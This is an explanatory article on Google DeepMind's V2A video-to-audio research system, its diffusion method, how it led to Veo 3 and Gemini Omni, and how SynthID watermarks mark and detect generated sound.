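# Google DeepMind's V2A video-to-audio system

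## How V2A generated sound for video

V2A, short for "video-to-audio", was a research system that generated a soundtrack for a video from its images and, optionally, a written description of the sound. Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, announced it on June 17, 2024. At that time, video generators could turn a sentence into a convincing few seconds of film, but the film was usually silent, so someone had to find or record the footsteps, engine noise and music and fit them to the picture by hand.

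Google DeepMind's *Generating audio for video* (2024) announced V2A with a set of short clips and their prompts. In the clips, a drummer played to a cheering crowd, a wolf howled at the moon, a baby dinosaur chirped in a jungle, and cars skidded to "angelic electronic music". In another, a character spoke a line about a delicious-looking turkey. The company watermarked the audio with SynthID, its tool for marking AI-generated media, and did not release V2A to the public.

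All the videos shown came from Veo, Google DeepMind's own video generator. V2A worked on finished video, so the source should not have mattered much, and The Decoder's *Google's Deepmind unveils V2A* (2024) named the rival generators Sora, Kling and Gen-3 as possible partners. Google DeepMind also said that V2A could add sound to archival material and silent films, but it showed no example of either.

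### A soundtrack that follows the picture

Video-to-audio generation means producing a soundtrack that matches an existing video in content and timing. *DIFF-FOLEY* (Luo, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier system for the same task, gives the example of a drummer. Any drum sound fits the content, but the snare has to sound when the stick hits it. People can notice when sound and picture are out of sync by as little as 25 milliseconds (Sony AI, *Unlocking the Future of Video-to-Audio Synthesis*, 2025), which is less than the duration of one frame of cinema film. Film studios employ Foley artists, who recreate such sounds with props while they watch the picture.

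Suppose a silent film from the 1910s shows a horse pulling a cart over cobblestones until the driver reins it in and shouts to someone off screen. A text-to-audio generator, which receives a written description but not the picture, can produce good hoofbeats from the words "horse on cobblestones". It can't stop them when the horse stops, so an editor has to cut and shift the recording. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Precise Video-to-Audio Generation with Cross-Modal Alignment in Latent Space* that sound designers still have to do this with text-based tools. Dubbing fits a recorded or synthetic voice to the driver's mouth but doesn't add hoofbeats.

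A video-to-audio system takes the frames as input and can in principle match each hoofbeat to the movement of the hoof that makes it. Speech is harder because the frames show that the driver is shouting but don't reliably show what, so a user of V2A would have had to supply the words as a transcript. Other sounds can be ambiguous too. As Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VidAudio-Bench*, a beach scene could go with the sound of waves or with relaxing music. Only the user can say which is wanted, so text prompts are useful even to a system that can work without them.

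### From pixels to waveform

Google DeepMind described V2A's pipeline in a short passage and a diagram. The system first encoded the video into a compressed representation and encoded the text prompts. A diffusion model then produced a compressed version of the audio by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the encoded video and prompts. A decoder turned the result into a waveform, the sequence of numbers that drives a loudspeaker, and the system combined it with the video.

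Compression reduces the amount of data the model has to process. Eight seconds of audio at 48,000 samples a second, a common rate in film and video, contain 384,000 values per channel. A diffusion model revises its whole output at every step, so 25 steps on the raw waveform would require 9.6 million updates for a mono clip. Developers usually avoid this by working on latents, compressed numerical representations that a decoder can later expand.

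Google DeepMind did not give the size of V2A's latents, but other published systems give a sense of the scale. Liu, Su and Shlizerman's *Tell What You Hear From What You See* (2024) uses an audio codec that replaces every 320 samples with four tokens, which are entries from fixed codebooks. At 16,000 samples a second, this reduces eight seconds of audio from 128,000 samples to 1,600 tokens. Luo and colleagues instead converted the audio to a spectrogram, an image-like map of the energy in each frequency band over time, and compressed that with the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They found that the encoder handled spectrograms well, although it had been trained only on images.

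The video and text serve as conditioning, which is information that steers what the model generates. The difficult part is conveying timing through it. Google DeepMind said that V2A needed no manual alignment but did not explain how the system matched each sound to its moment. Luo and colleagues addressed timing before training their generator by training one encoder for pictures and another for sounds. They rewarded similar outputs when a picture and a sound came from the same moment, and dissimilar outputs when they came from different moments in the same video or from different videos. The resulting picture features contain clues about when a sound should occur.

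Tran and colleagues skipped that stage and limited which video frames each instant of audio can draw on. Their system, Flowley, gives full weight to the frame at the same instant and progressively less to its neighbors, reaching zero four frames away (half a second at their frame rate). Flowley scored 89.37% on an automatic test of alignment, compared with 87.61% for an otherwise identical model that could draw on all frames.

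### Why diffusion, and how it works

The V2A team also tried autoregressive models, which produce a sequence one element at a time, each depending on those before it. Most chatbots write text this way. The method suits sound, which unfolds in time, but it is slow because the model must finish the earlier seconds of a clip before it can begin the last. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the autoregressive system Im2Wav took 6.41 seconds per clip on average, while their own diffusion system, Diff-Foley, took 0.38 seconds.

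Google DeepMind gave a different reason for choosing diffusion, saying that it produced the most realistic and compelling results for synchronizing sound with video. The company released no side-by-side comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was.

The equations that follow describe the common method. Google DeepMind did not publish V2A's own. In training, developers take the latent of a real recording, z_0, and mix it with random noise, n:

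z_t = √a_t · z_0 + √(1 − a_t) · n

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so the recording gradually disappears into the noise. The model receives the noisy latent z_t, the step t and the conditioning c, and it outputs e, an estimate of the noise. Training reduces the average squared error of that estimate, which is the standard denoising objective:

L = E ‖n − e(z_t, t, c)‖²

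If a number in the latent has a clean value of 1, the noise is also 1 and a_t is 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Estimating the noise as 0.9 would give a squared error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. A perfect estimate would let the system recover the clean value exactly, since (1.4 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 1. Real estimates are imperfect, especially when the input is nearly pure noise, so the system removes a little noise, estimates again and repeats. Diff-Foley did this 25 times per clip. Different starting noise produces a different soundtrack, which fits Google DeepMind's statement that V2A could generate an unlimited number of soundtracks for one video.

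Prompts usually take effect through a further calculation called guidance. V2A accepted a positive prompt, naming sounds to steer toward, and a negative prompt, naming sounds to steer away from. In the usual method the model makes two noise estimates at every step, e_pos with the positive prompt and e_neg with the negative one, and the system combines them:

e = e_neg + w(e_pos − e_neg)

The weight w sets the strength of the steering. If e_neg is 0.2, e_pos is 0.5 and w is 3, the result is 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1, compared with 0.5 from the positive prompt alone. Amplifying the difference between the two estimates pushes the sound away from whatever the negative prompt describes. When w is 1, the negative prompt has no effect.

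Luo and colleagues used a weight of 4.5, and Tran and colleagues used 7.5, both with an empty input in place of a negative prompt. This works only if the model learns to make estimates without its usual information, so Luo and colleagues randomly hid the video features 20% of the time during training.

### What the annotations added

A model trained only on video with its original sound can learn that dogs tend to come with barking, but it can't follow a prompt because it hasn't learned what the word "barking" means. Google DeepMind therefore added AI-generated descriptions of the sound and transcripts of spoken dialogue to V2A's training data. The descriptions connected words with sounds and the scenes in which they occur. The transcripts did the same for speech, so that a user could ask for a particular line. According to Google DeepMind, the descriptions and transcripts also improved audio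 quality.

DeepMind published no measurement of that improvement, but Tran and colleagues have since tested a similar idea. They found that public datasets for this task mostly have labels of fewer than ten words. They used one AI model to write detailed descriptions of the sound in training videos, based on both picture and audio, then trained a second model to write such descriptions from the picture alone. When they added the descriptions to MMAudio, a video-to-audio model from Sony AI, one measure of the distance between generated and real audio fell from 0.57 to 0.39. For Flowley, it fell only from 0.42 to 0.39.

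But the descriptions have to be good. Tran and colleagues had instructed the first model to watch for irrelevant background noise and speech in the recordings. Flowley scored 18.25 for audio quality with no added descriptions. Its score fell to 15.16 with descriptions produced without those instructions, and rose to 19.68 with descriptions produced with them. They also tried an older method that describes picture and sound separately, but its acoustic model frequently confused the rumble of a car engine with a lion's roar, a mistake that a generator learns when it trains on such text. Google DeepMind did not say how it checked V2A's annotations.

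### Stated limits and missing information

Google DeepMind acknowledged that distortions or visual artifacts in a video could noticeably lower V2A's audio quality if they were unlike anything in the training data. This may have been an obstacle to adding sound to silent films, a use the company advertised, because old film is often scratched, faded and unsteady. There is no way to know without a silent-film demonstration. The company also acknowledged that lip synchronization was often "uncanny", in part because the paired video generator might never have received the words that the character was supposed to say.

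TechCrunch's *DeepMind’s new AI generates soundtracks and dialogue for videos* (2024) found the audio not especially convincing and quoted a colleague's description of it as "a smorgasbord of stereotypical sounds". This is one newsroom's reaction to a few selected clips, and it would matter little if measurements were available. But Google DeepMind reported no benchmark scores and disclosed neither the model's size nor its dataset, so nobody outside the company could rank V2A against other systems.

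In June 2024, TechCrunch asked Google DeepMind whether V2A's training data included copyrighted work and whether the creators knew, but had received no answer when it published. Google has since said more about its AI training in general. In September 2024, YouTube said in *Our commitment to responsible AI development* that it and Google use uploaded content to improve their products, including through machine learning and AI applications, consistent with the terms creators accept.

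Many creators learned of this only in June 2025, when CNBC reported that Google trains Gemini, its general-purpose AI model, and Veo 3, a later version of Veo, on YouTube videos. Creators cannot opt out, and it is unclear how many of the platform's more than 20 billion videos Google uses, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*. Thubron's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI* reports that Google confirmed the practice but said it uses only a subset of videos and honors its agreements with creators and media companies.

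The dispute reached the courts in March 2026, when independent musicians sued Google over the training of a different product, its music generator Lyria 3. According to OECD's *Google Sued Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on YouTube Music* (2026), Google's position is that YouTube's terms give it a broad license. YouTube is a plausible source of V2A's training data, given Google's later practice and the amount of video with sound that the task requires, but Google DeepMind has not confirmed it.

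### V2A among published systems

Google DeepMind wrote that V2A stood out from existing video-to-audio systems because it could understand raw pixels and because a text prompt was optional, but earlier systems had also worked without text. Diff-Foley, which Luo and colleagues published a year earlier, produced eight seconds of sound from video alone, using four small frames per second. Given a silent clip of a golfer, it correctly placed the sound of the stroke at the fourth second, while the older systems in the same comparison, which also took no text prompts, did not. Among commercial products, TechCrunch pointed to Pika and GenreX, which had already trained models to predict suitable music or effects for a scene.

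"Raw pixels" could have a narrower meaning. Diff-Foley passed its frames through a separately trained encoder before they reached the diffusion model. But V2A also encoded the video first, and Google DeepMind did not explain how its encoder differed.

The stronger case for V2A is its range. Luo and colleagues left speech out of one of their training sets, reasoning that nobody expects a model to produce meaningful speech from video alone. V2A generated music and sound effects, and also attempted dialogue with the help of transcripts. Accepting optional text along with video was also less common than using video alone. Later in 2024, Liu and colleagues still described a lack of text control as a general shortcoming of existing methods. They offered their own system as a remedy, which takes a video and an optional prompt, and acknowledged that several other groups had partly similar goals at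 the same time.

Such systems have since become smaller and easier to obtain. The smallest version of MMAudio, which Sony AI described in March 2025, has 157 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It generates an eight-second clip in 1.23 seconds, and its code is free to use. Flowley, from July 2026, is about the same size. Tran and colleagues compared it with Movie Gen Audio, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that was trained on roughly 2,500 times as much data. With the added sound descriptions, Flowley scored slightly higher for audio quality, at 8.18 against 8.01. It scored much lower on how well the sound matched the content of the scene, at 25.78 against 35.86. These results suggest that a small model can produce clean audio, but choosing the right sound for an unfamiliar scene may still depend on broad training data.

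Automatic scores of this kind should be read with some caution. Flowley trailed three other systems on the alignment test, yet people who watched the clips preferred its timing to theirs. Tran and colleagues suspect that two of the three had an advantage because they use the same video encoder as the test.

The human voice remains the hardest part of generating sound for video. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on a benchmark of 1,634 clips divided among sound effects, music, speech and singing. Most did reasonably well on effects and music, but clearly worse on speech and singing. The researchers suggest that one likely reason is that the usual training sets consist mainly of environmental sounds. ReWaS produced well-articulated gibberish, even though it had the highest score for intelligible speech.

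Longer prompts did not reliably help. When Zhang and colleagues added detailed descriptions of the picture to the prompt, MMAudio's score for producing singing when asked for singing fell from 0.935 to 0.553. The gains that Tran and colleagues reported came from descriptions of sound, which suggests that what the text describes matters more than its length.

V2A was not among the 11 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and their speech results would not apply to it directly because the models received no transcript and had to invent the words, whereas a V2A user could supply them. Their lip-synchronization measure is closer to the problem Google DeepMind had described, since it measures the timing of the voice, not the words. When the models generated speech from video with only a brief instruction, the worst model's average timing error was more than eight times the best model's.

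## How video with sound reached Google's products

V2A added sound to finished video. Veo 3, which Google released in May 2025, instead used joint audio-video generation, producing picture and sound together in one process. Joint generation matters most for speech, where V2A was weakest, because the mouth and the voice can both still change until the clip is complete.

### What went wrong in the turkey clip

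For its talking character, Google DeepMind published a prompt made up of the word "Music" and the transcript "this turkey looks amazing, I'm so hungry". The company labeled it an audio prompt, which fits its admission that the video model might never have received the words.

Veo generated plausible mouth movements for a person talking, but not for any particular sentence. V2A then had to fit a specific sentence to them. English speakers close their lips to make an "m", and the turkey line has two, in "amazing" and "I'm", both in the second half. If the mouth on screen closes twice at the start and then stays open, no natural reading of the line will fit. V2A could delay or stretch a word but couldn't change the picture, so the speech would be either out of sync with the lips or garbled.

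Training probably didn't prepare V2A for a transcript that conflicts with the speaker's lip movements. In most real footage, the speech matches the lips, so a model rarely encounters such a mismatch.

It would be easy to conclude that sound should never come second, but that doesn't follow. Let v be the video, a the audio and c everything the user has asked for, including the dialogue. The chain rule of probability gives:

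p(v, a | c) = p(v | c) · p(a | v, c)

The left side is the probability of a picture and a soundtrack together, which a joint model is trained to approximate. The right side describes a two-stage system, which generates a picture to match the request and then a sound to match both. The two sides are always equal, so two perfect models working in sequence would produce the same clips, in the same proportions, as one perfect joint model. Generating the sound first also works, and animators often record the voices before drawing the mouths to fit.

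But c has to be the same throughout. Suppose the request consists of a description of the scene, d, and a transcript, s. The first stage should then sample from p(v | d, s). A video model that never receives the transcript samples from p(v | d), and the two stages together produce:

p(v | d) · p(a | v, d, s)

Generating video without the transcript generally produces a different distribution of clips from generating it with the transcript. If one in 50 clips that fit the description has mouth movements that suit the turkey line, a perfect video model would always draw a suitable mouth with the transcript, but only 2% of the time without it. Even a perfect audio model couldn't repair the other 98%. The mismatch that Google DeepMind described came from leaving the transcript out of the first stage, and giving it to Veo would have removed that cause.

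Joint generation has a practical advantage because real models are imperfect. A two-stage system passes the first model's mistakes on to the second, and V2A's sound got worse when the video contained unfamiliar distortions. The second model also can't change the video, even when moving a lip closure by a tenth of a second would be the easiest fix. However, a two-stage system works on footage from any source and can produce many soundtracks for the same video.

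### How Veo 3 generates both at once

Google's technical report *Veo* describes Veo 3's design in a single paragraph. The system has two autoencoders, one for video and one for audio, which are networks that compress data into representations called latents and reconstruct it. The video latents are arranged in space and time, and the audio latents only in time. A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, then removes noise from both sets of latents in a single diffusion process.

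Google did not publish its training objective, but the standard one extends easily to two kinds of data. The network estimates the noise in both latents at once, and training reduces the sum of the two errors, marked v for video and a for audio:

L = E [ ‖n_v − e_v(z_v, z_a, t, c)‖² + ‖n_a − e_a(z_v, z_a, t, c)‖² ]

Each estimate depends on both the video and audio latents. The mouth and the voice are both vague at an early step, and as the noise decreases, a lip closure and an "m" can come to occur at the same moment. The separate autoencoders don't prevent this alignment because they only compress and decode.

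The user's text also steers the whole process. *Build with Veo 3, now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Martins and Odoom, 2025) gives a sample prompt that describes picture, speech and a sound effect together. In it, a felt hamster stirs a pot and mutters a line about the recipe, and then the pot erupts with a loud pop. Veo 3 therefore changed two things at once, because it generated picture and sound jointly and had the dialogue available when drawing the mouth. Either change could explain better lip synchronization, and Google has not published a test that separates their effects.

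Dumitru Erhan, who works on video models at Google DeepMind, defended the joint design at a conference in mid-2026. In the transcript published with AI Engineer's *Generative Media Beyond the Demo* (2026), he argues that a person speaking is one event that produces both the sound and the lip movement, so it "only makes sense to generate them at the same time". He said developers had previously generated the pixels and then adjusted the lips separately to match generated audio, with very bad results.

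Erhan explained why lips and voice are so closely related, but by the chain rule a two-stage system can also capture that relationship if both stages have the full request. The shared cause is a reason to expect one network to learn the relationship more easily, though only experiments can settle whether it does. V2A also differed from the older practice he criticized, because it left the lips unchanged and fitted the voice to them.

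The same reasoning applies to acoustics as well as lips, since a large, bare room changes both how a scene looks and how a voice echoes in it. The panel's host remarked that AI videos are often recognizable because the speech has studio quality wherever the speaker is standing. Generating video and sound together evidently doesn't guarantee convincing acoustics. Erhan thought more or better data could fix the remaining audio faults in Gemini Omni, a newer Google model.

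### How Google measured the result

For Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), human raters compared Veo 3's clips head to head with those of other systems. They judged video with audio on 527 prompts from MovieGenBench, a benchmark released by Meta, and video alone on another 1,003 prompts. The audio test compared Veo 3 with Meta's Movie Gen, WAN 2.1, Kling 2.0, and Kling 2.0 with sound added by Sony AI's MMAudio.

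Google reported that Veo 3 came first for overall preference and for following prompts accurately. The card gives no figures for either result, so readers can't tell how large Veo 3's lead was. It also doesn't give the number of raters or separate results for sound quality or synchronization.

Kling with MMAudio is the most useful comparison because it is a two-stage system, like Veo with V2A. But it had a different video generator and different training data, so a win for Veo 3 doesn't show that joint generation was the reason. Kling 2.0 without MMAudio was presumably silent, so beating it in a test of video with sound means little.

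Preference is also an imprecise measure. Erhan said his team wrote descriptions of real videos, generated new versions with Omni and asked people which they preferred. People largely preferred the generated versions, which were sharper and had more pleasing skin tones, but Erhan said these were not more realistic. Veo 3's raters could likewise have chosen a clip for its picture and paid little attention to the sound.

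### Is Veo 3 a renamed V2A?

When Veo 3 came out, TechCrunch inferred that it was probably based on DeepMind's earlier video-to-audio work. The inference is reasonable because both systems use diffusion on compressed audio, and Google trained both with AI-written descriptions. In its 2024 announcement, DeepMind had also presented V2A as a way to bring sound to generated films, which Veo 3 did 11 months later.

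Google has not confirmed the connection in its main documents on Veo 3. The launch post, the technical report and the model card don't mention V2A, and Erhan didn't mention it when he explained the joint design.

The V2A announcement names 34 main contributors and thanks many others, but the Veo 3 report and model card name nobody, so these documents don't allow a full comparison of the two teams. Eli Collins, a Google DeepMind vice president, links the projects at the management level. The V2A team thanked him for guidance, and he wrote the post that launched Veo 3. Erhan is not in the V2A credits and said that audio became part of his work with Veo 3. This would fit either a video team that took over colleagues' audio research or one that started afresh.

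Veo 3's architecture shows that it is not a renamed V2A, because V2A needed a finished video as input, while Veo 3 generates video and sound together. Google may well have used data, components or experience from V2A to build Veo 3, but this is unconfirmed.

### From Veo 3 to Gemini Omni

Collins (2025) announced Veo 3 on May 20, 2025, in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*. His examples of its sound were city traffic, birdsong in a park and dialogue between characters. Subscribers to Google's Ultra plan in the United States could use it that day in the Gemini app and in Flow, a new filmmaking tool. Businesses could use it through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI.

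Developers got access next, on July 17, when Google opened a paid preview through its Gemini API. Video with sound cost $0.75 per second, or $45 per minute. The preview kept V2A's negative prompt. In sample code from Fortin and colleagues, the prompt describes a golden retriever in a field of sunflowers, and the negative prompt is "barking, woofing".

At first, several of Flow's features still produced silent clips. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* (Gallegos and Iljic, 2025) announced sound for three of them on October 15. "Ingredients to Video" builds a scene from reference images, "Frames to Video" fills the gap between a first and a last image, and "Extend" continues an existing clip. By then, users had made more than 275 million videos in Flow, including silent ones from Veo 2.

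Gemini Omni came next, and Google Cloud's chief executive, Kurian (2026), presented it to business customers on May 19, 2026. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, the first version, Omni Flash, accepts text, images, audio and video, and users can edit the result by describing changes in conversation. Google released it in the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube Shorts. A developer preview followed about six weeks later, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Google Cloud launches Nano Banana 2 Lite & Omni Flash*.

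Less is public about how Omni generates sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer that outputs video with audio, but it doesn't specify whether Omni uses Veo 3's joint diffusion process. Google DeepMind also postponed publishing quality results until the developer release.

By October 2026, Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* recommended Omni Flash as the default and Veo 3.1 for particular needs, such as control over the last frame. Google released Omni 1.2 Flash on November 5. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports a clip length of 15 seconds and a 30% price cut. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, writes that Google also promised more natural speech.

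### Adding sound to a finished clip

None of these releases was a public version of V2A, though two Google products come close to doing its job.

Since February 18, 2026, Gemini app users have been able to upload a photo or video to the music generator Lyria 3 and receive a 30-second track that fits its mood (Yawili and Hamed Torres, 2026, *A new way to express yourself*). This loosely covers the musical part of V2A's work, but the announcement doesn't mention footsteps, spoken dialogue, or music timed to events on screen.

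Omni comes closer to V2A's task of adding sound to existing video. One of Google's launch examples pairs footage of someone touching the leaves of a fern with a prompt for harp sounds "synchronized to when I touch each fern leaf". V2A was built for this kind of timing. But the same prompt also makes the plant glowing and translucent and surrounds it with fireflies, so the example doesn't show sound being added to an unchanged picture. In the same post, Google said it was still testing edits to the audio and speech in videos.

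Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 accepts video uploads of up to 10 seconds, according to Google's developer guide, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, though users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom can't edit their own footage. The model tries to generate a suitable audio track by default. It has no separate negative prompt, so users write instructions such as "No dialogue" in the main prompt. An August 2026 version of the guide doesn't include adding a soundtrack among the five tasks developers can select, which are text to video, image to video, reference to video, editing and extension.

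A user could still upload a silent clip, ask for sound and add the guide's suggested phrase, "Keep everything else the same", but Omni returns a new video instead of adding a soundtrack to the original frames. Google DeepMind acknowledges that complete consistency across edits remains a challenge. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* also lists separate audio input and output as unsupported, so a developer can't request the soundtrack alone and attach it to the original.

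A joint model could in principle generate sound for an existing video, as V2A does. Rearranging the chain rule gives p(a | v, c) = p(v, a | c) / p(v | c), so a model of picture and sound together implicitly contains a model of the sound for a given picture. Developers could encode a finished clip, hold its video latents fixed and remove noise only from the audio. Google has not announced a product that does this. The menu on Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* page in November 2026 included Veo, Omni, Lyria and a line of speech models, but no video-to-audio model.

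This hardly matters to someone making a new clip, since the sound now comes with the picture. It matters more to an archive that wants to add hoofbeats to a silent film from the 1910s. Omni could return a few seconds of a horse on cobblestones with convincing sound, but the archive would have to check whether the picture still showed the original horse.

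## What a SynthID watermark shows about generated sound

In the V2A announcement, Google DeepMind said it had built its SynthID tools into the research "to watermark all AI-generated content" and help guard against misuse. If an archive added generated hoofbeats to a film from the 1910s, a watermark might help someone who found a copy years later identify the added sound. The company did not say how robust the watermark was in V2A's audio, or who outside the company could check for it.

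### Watermarks, labels, credentials and guesses

An imperceptible watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to the sound or picture itself. People can't hear or see it, but a matching detector can find it. Anyone can read a visible label without a detector, but the label exists only in the picture, so it is lost when someone extracts the sound. Search Engine Journal reported that in 2026 Google let Gemini users turn off the visible label, except in countries that require one by law, while the SynthID watermark stayed in place.

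Signed metadata is a record stored with the media. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* compares them to a digital passport. Each program that edits the file adds to its history and signs it cryptographically, and changing the file without properly updating this history produces an error. Makers of ordinary devices and editing software can also issue credentials, so the credentials can support a claim that a recording is genuine, which SynthID can't do. However, re-saving a file can remove them.

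Captions that disclose AI use are even easier to lose. In June 2025, fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2025) traced a clip of a fake news report about a pothole to a post whose caption mentioned AI and Veo 3. Viewers elsewhere had taken the clip for real news.

Other detectors estimate whether a file is synthetic by looking for artifacts, the small errors that generators leave behind. They need no cooperation from the company that built the generator. However, Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) warns that such classifiers often work well only on particular tasks and can label human work as AI-generated. Google DeepMind was promoting SynthID as an alternative. Its example was text, but sound probably has the same problem. Generators also leave fewer errors as they improve, whereas a watermark doesn't depend on errors.

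### How SynthID marks audio

Google first used SynthID on sound in November 2023, for its music generator Lyria. According to Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023), the software converts the audio wave into a spectrogram and adds the watermark there. Google DeepMind's *SynthID* explains that the software then converts the watermarked spectrogram back into a waveform, using properties of the audio to keep the watermark inaudible.

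A spectrogram is an image of a sound's energy, with time running from left to right and pitch from bottom to top. A steady whistle appears as a horizontal line and a hoofbeat as a vertical streak. The watermark is a slight change to the values in this image.

Google uses trained neural networks for SynthID and has not published the details of its audio method. A simpler textbook scheme shows how a detector can find something that nobody can hear. Let X be the values in the spectrogram, adjusted so that they vary around zero, and let W be a secret pattern of +1s and −1s of the same size. The software adds a weak copy of the pattern, with strength s:

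X′ = X + s · W

To check a file, the detector multiplies each value by the matching entry in the pattern and takes the average. Since every entry of W multiplied by itself is 1, this gives:

average(X′ · W) = average(X · W) + s

The sound is unrelated to the secret pattern, so the first term on the right is close to zero when there are many values. If the values typically vary by 1, that term is usually around 0.01 for 10,000 values, and a mark of strength 0.05 stands out. With 100 values, the term is usually around 0.1, which is large enough to hide the same mark. The mark is therefore easier to detect in a longer clip. Increasing s also makes it easier to detect, but eventually people would hear it.

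SynthID puts a watermark in the pixels of every video frame, using a technique based on the one for still images. This watermark is separate from the one in the sound, so either can be present without the other.

### Where the mark is in a Veo or Omni clip

Google says that Veo 3 and Omni outputs have SynthID watermarks. The two models' cards and Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* don't say whether the watermark is in the soundtrack, the frames or both.

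Google's detection tools provide better evidence. Since December 2025, Gemini app users have been able to upload a video and ask whether Google AI made it. Google says Gemini then looks for SynthID in both the audio and the visual track. In Google's sample reply, Gemini finds a mark in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the visuals. PPC Land took the announcement to mean that Google embeds the mark in both tracks. Google said only that Gemini scans both, but it would have little reason to scan soundtracks that never had a mark. Veo 3 and Omni clips therefore very probably have a mark in each track.

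If SynthID marks the audio and frames of a Veo clip separately, the sound keeps its own mark when someone extracts it, and the silent video keeps the marks in its frames. Replacing the soundtrack with a real recording removes the audio mark but leaves those in the frames.

When V2A added sound to archival film, it would have produced the opposite combination, with a watermark in the new audio and none in the old frames. Google's sample reply describes this result correctly. MediaPost's *Gemini Can Now Identify When Videos Are Generated By Google AI* includes a different sample, in which Gemini concludes that Google AI made or edited both the sound and the picture, but the only evidence it gives is a watermark in the first seven seconds of audio. The same reasoning would wrongly identify the archive's real footage of a horse as AI-generated.

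### How a watermark could limit misuse

Google wrote in the Veo 3 model card that watermarking can mitigate deepfakes "in part", and Google DeepMind has said that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet". A watermark can stop a fake clip from deceiving someone only if the generator added it, it survives any later changes to the file, and someone with access to a detector thinks to use it.

SynthID coverage is good within Google's own products. Google says every Omni video has a mark, and Google Labs says the same of everything users make with Veo in Flow. By October 2026, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao had also adopted SynthID, and Apple was due to follow, but many generators remained outside this group. Anyone who runs an open model such as MMAudio on their own computer can leave out a watermarking step. People who intend to deceive can choose tools that don't add a mark, so harmful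 clips are probably less likely to have one than generated clips overall.

### Does the mark survive editing?

Google DeepMind says the audio watermark survives many common changes, including added noise, MP3 compression and speeding up or slowing down a track, but gives no detection rates. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 22 audio watermarking schemes, found that developers often support such claims with tests against only a few kinds of attack. The survey's own test framework includes 22 kinds of attack in 109 configurations.

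The best published figure for SynthID is for images. In October 2025, DeepMind researchers reported that a version for outside partners detected 99.72% of marked images after worst-case alterations, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37%. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that these are Google's own results and that the documents for its public detector contain no accuracy rates.

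Results for other audio watermarks are much less reassuring. *P2Mark* (2025) compared its own scheme with two well-known ones, AudioSeal and WavMark. All three did poorly when the researchers added white noise or filtered out high frequencies. AudioSeal was also sensitive to AAC, a compression format common in online video. These changes can happen to a file without anyone trying to remove the watermark.

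*LambdaMark* (2026) reports that after one type of distortion, AudioSeal detected 4% of marked speech clips and WavMark detected 18%. Neither flagged any unmarked clips. AudioMarkNet, tested on different recordings, detected 5% of marked clips, and only about five in seven of the clips it flagged were marked.

Neural codecs, which compress sound and then rebuild it, are a newer problem for watermarks. They are designed to preserve what a listener would notice, so they can discard a watermark that is designed to be inaudible. *CRAW* (2026) describes current methods as collapsing under neural compression. *MusicMark* (2026) also found that marks added to finished music were fragile. Its method builds the mark into the music during generation, and its detector still recognized every marked track after neural compression.

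All four papers propose a new scheme, so their authors benefit when older ones look weak. *P2Mark* is the most persuasive on this point because its own method failed too. None of the figures is for SynthID, but as Google described it in 2023, SynthID adds its mark to finished audio, the approach *MusicMark* found fragile. Google may have trained SynthID to be more robust, or changed it since, but without published tests on audio there is no way to tell.

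Deliberate removal is harder for a watermark to withstand than ordinary editing. Internet users have built tools they claim remove SynthID marks, according to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication.

### Who can check a sound file

When Google announced V2A, it did not offer the public a way to check sound as it did for images. Its early SynthID page described a public check for images, through Search and Chrome, but none for audio. Google released the first version of the SynthID Detector, a dedicated website, in May 2025. It could show which segments of an audio track had a mark, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*, but only early testers could use it. Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) pointed out in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* that it worked mainly on the output of Google's own services.

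Both restrictions have since eased. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced the Detector's public launch on October 7, 2026. The Detector accepts sound on its own in six formats, including WAV and MP3, and detects marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), Google confirmed that people can use it only by signing in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

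People can also upload an image, video or audio clip to Gemini, Search or Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Gemini recognizes only Google's marks. It accepts audio files under an hour long and videos under 90 seconds, and allows about 10 checks of each kind in 24 hours.

Gemini also uses its own reasoning to write the reply, so users don't see the detector's result directly. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) reported that Gemini had confused SynthID results within a single chat. The Detector simply reports whether it detected a watermark and marks the relevant segments of a video or audio file.

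### What the answer means

Suppose 1,000 fake clips are circulating, 300 of them from Google's models, and a detector for Google's watermarks finds 90% of those 300. It flags 270 clips and leaves 730 unflagged. Of the 730, 30 have Google watermarks that the detector missed, and the other 700 never had one.

If we add 1,000 real clips and the detector wrongly flags one, 270 of the 271 flagged clips are fake, or 99.6%. Of the 1,729 unflagged clips, 730 are fake, or 42%. A randomly chosen clip had a 50% chance of being fake before the check, so a flag makes it almost certain that a clip is fake, while the absence of a flag lowers the chance only slightly.

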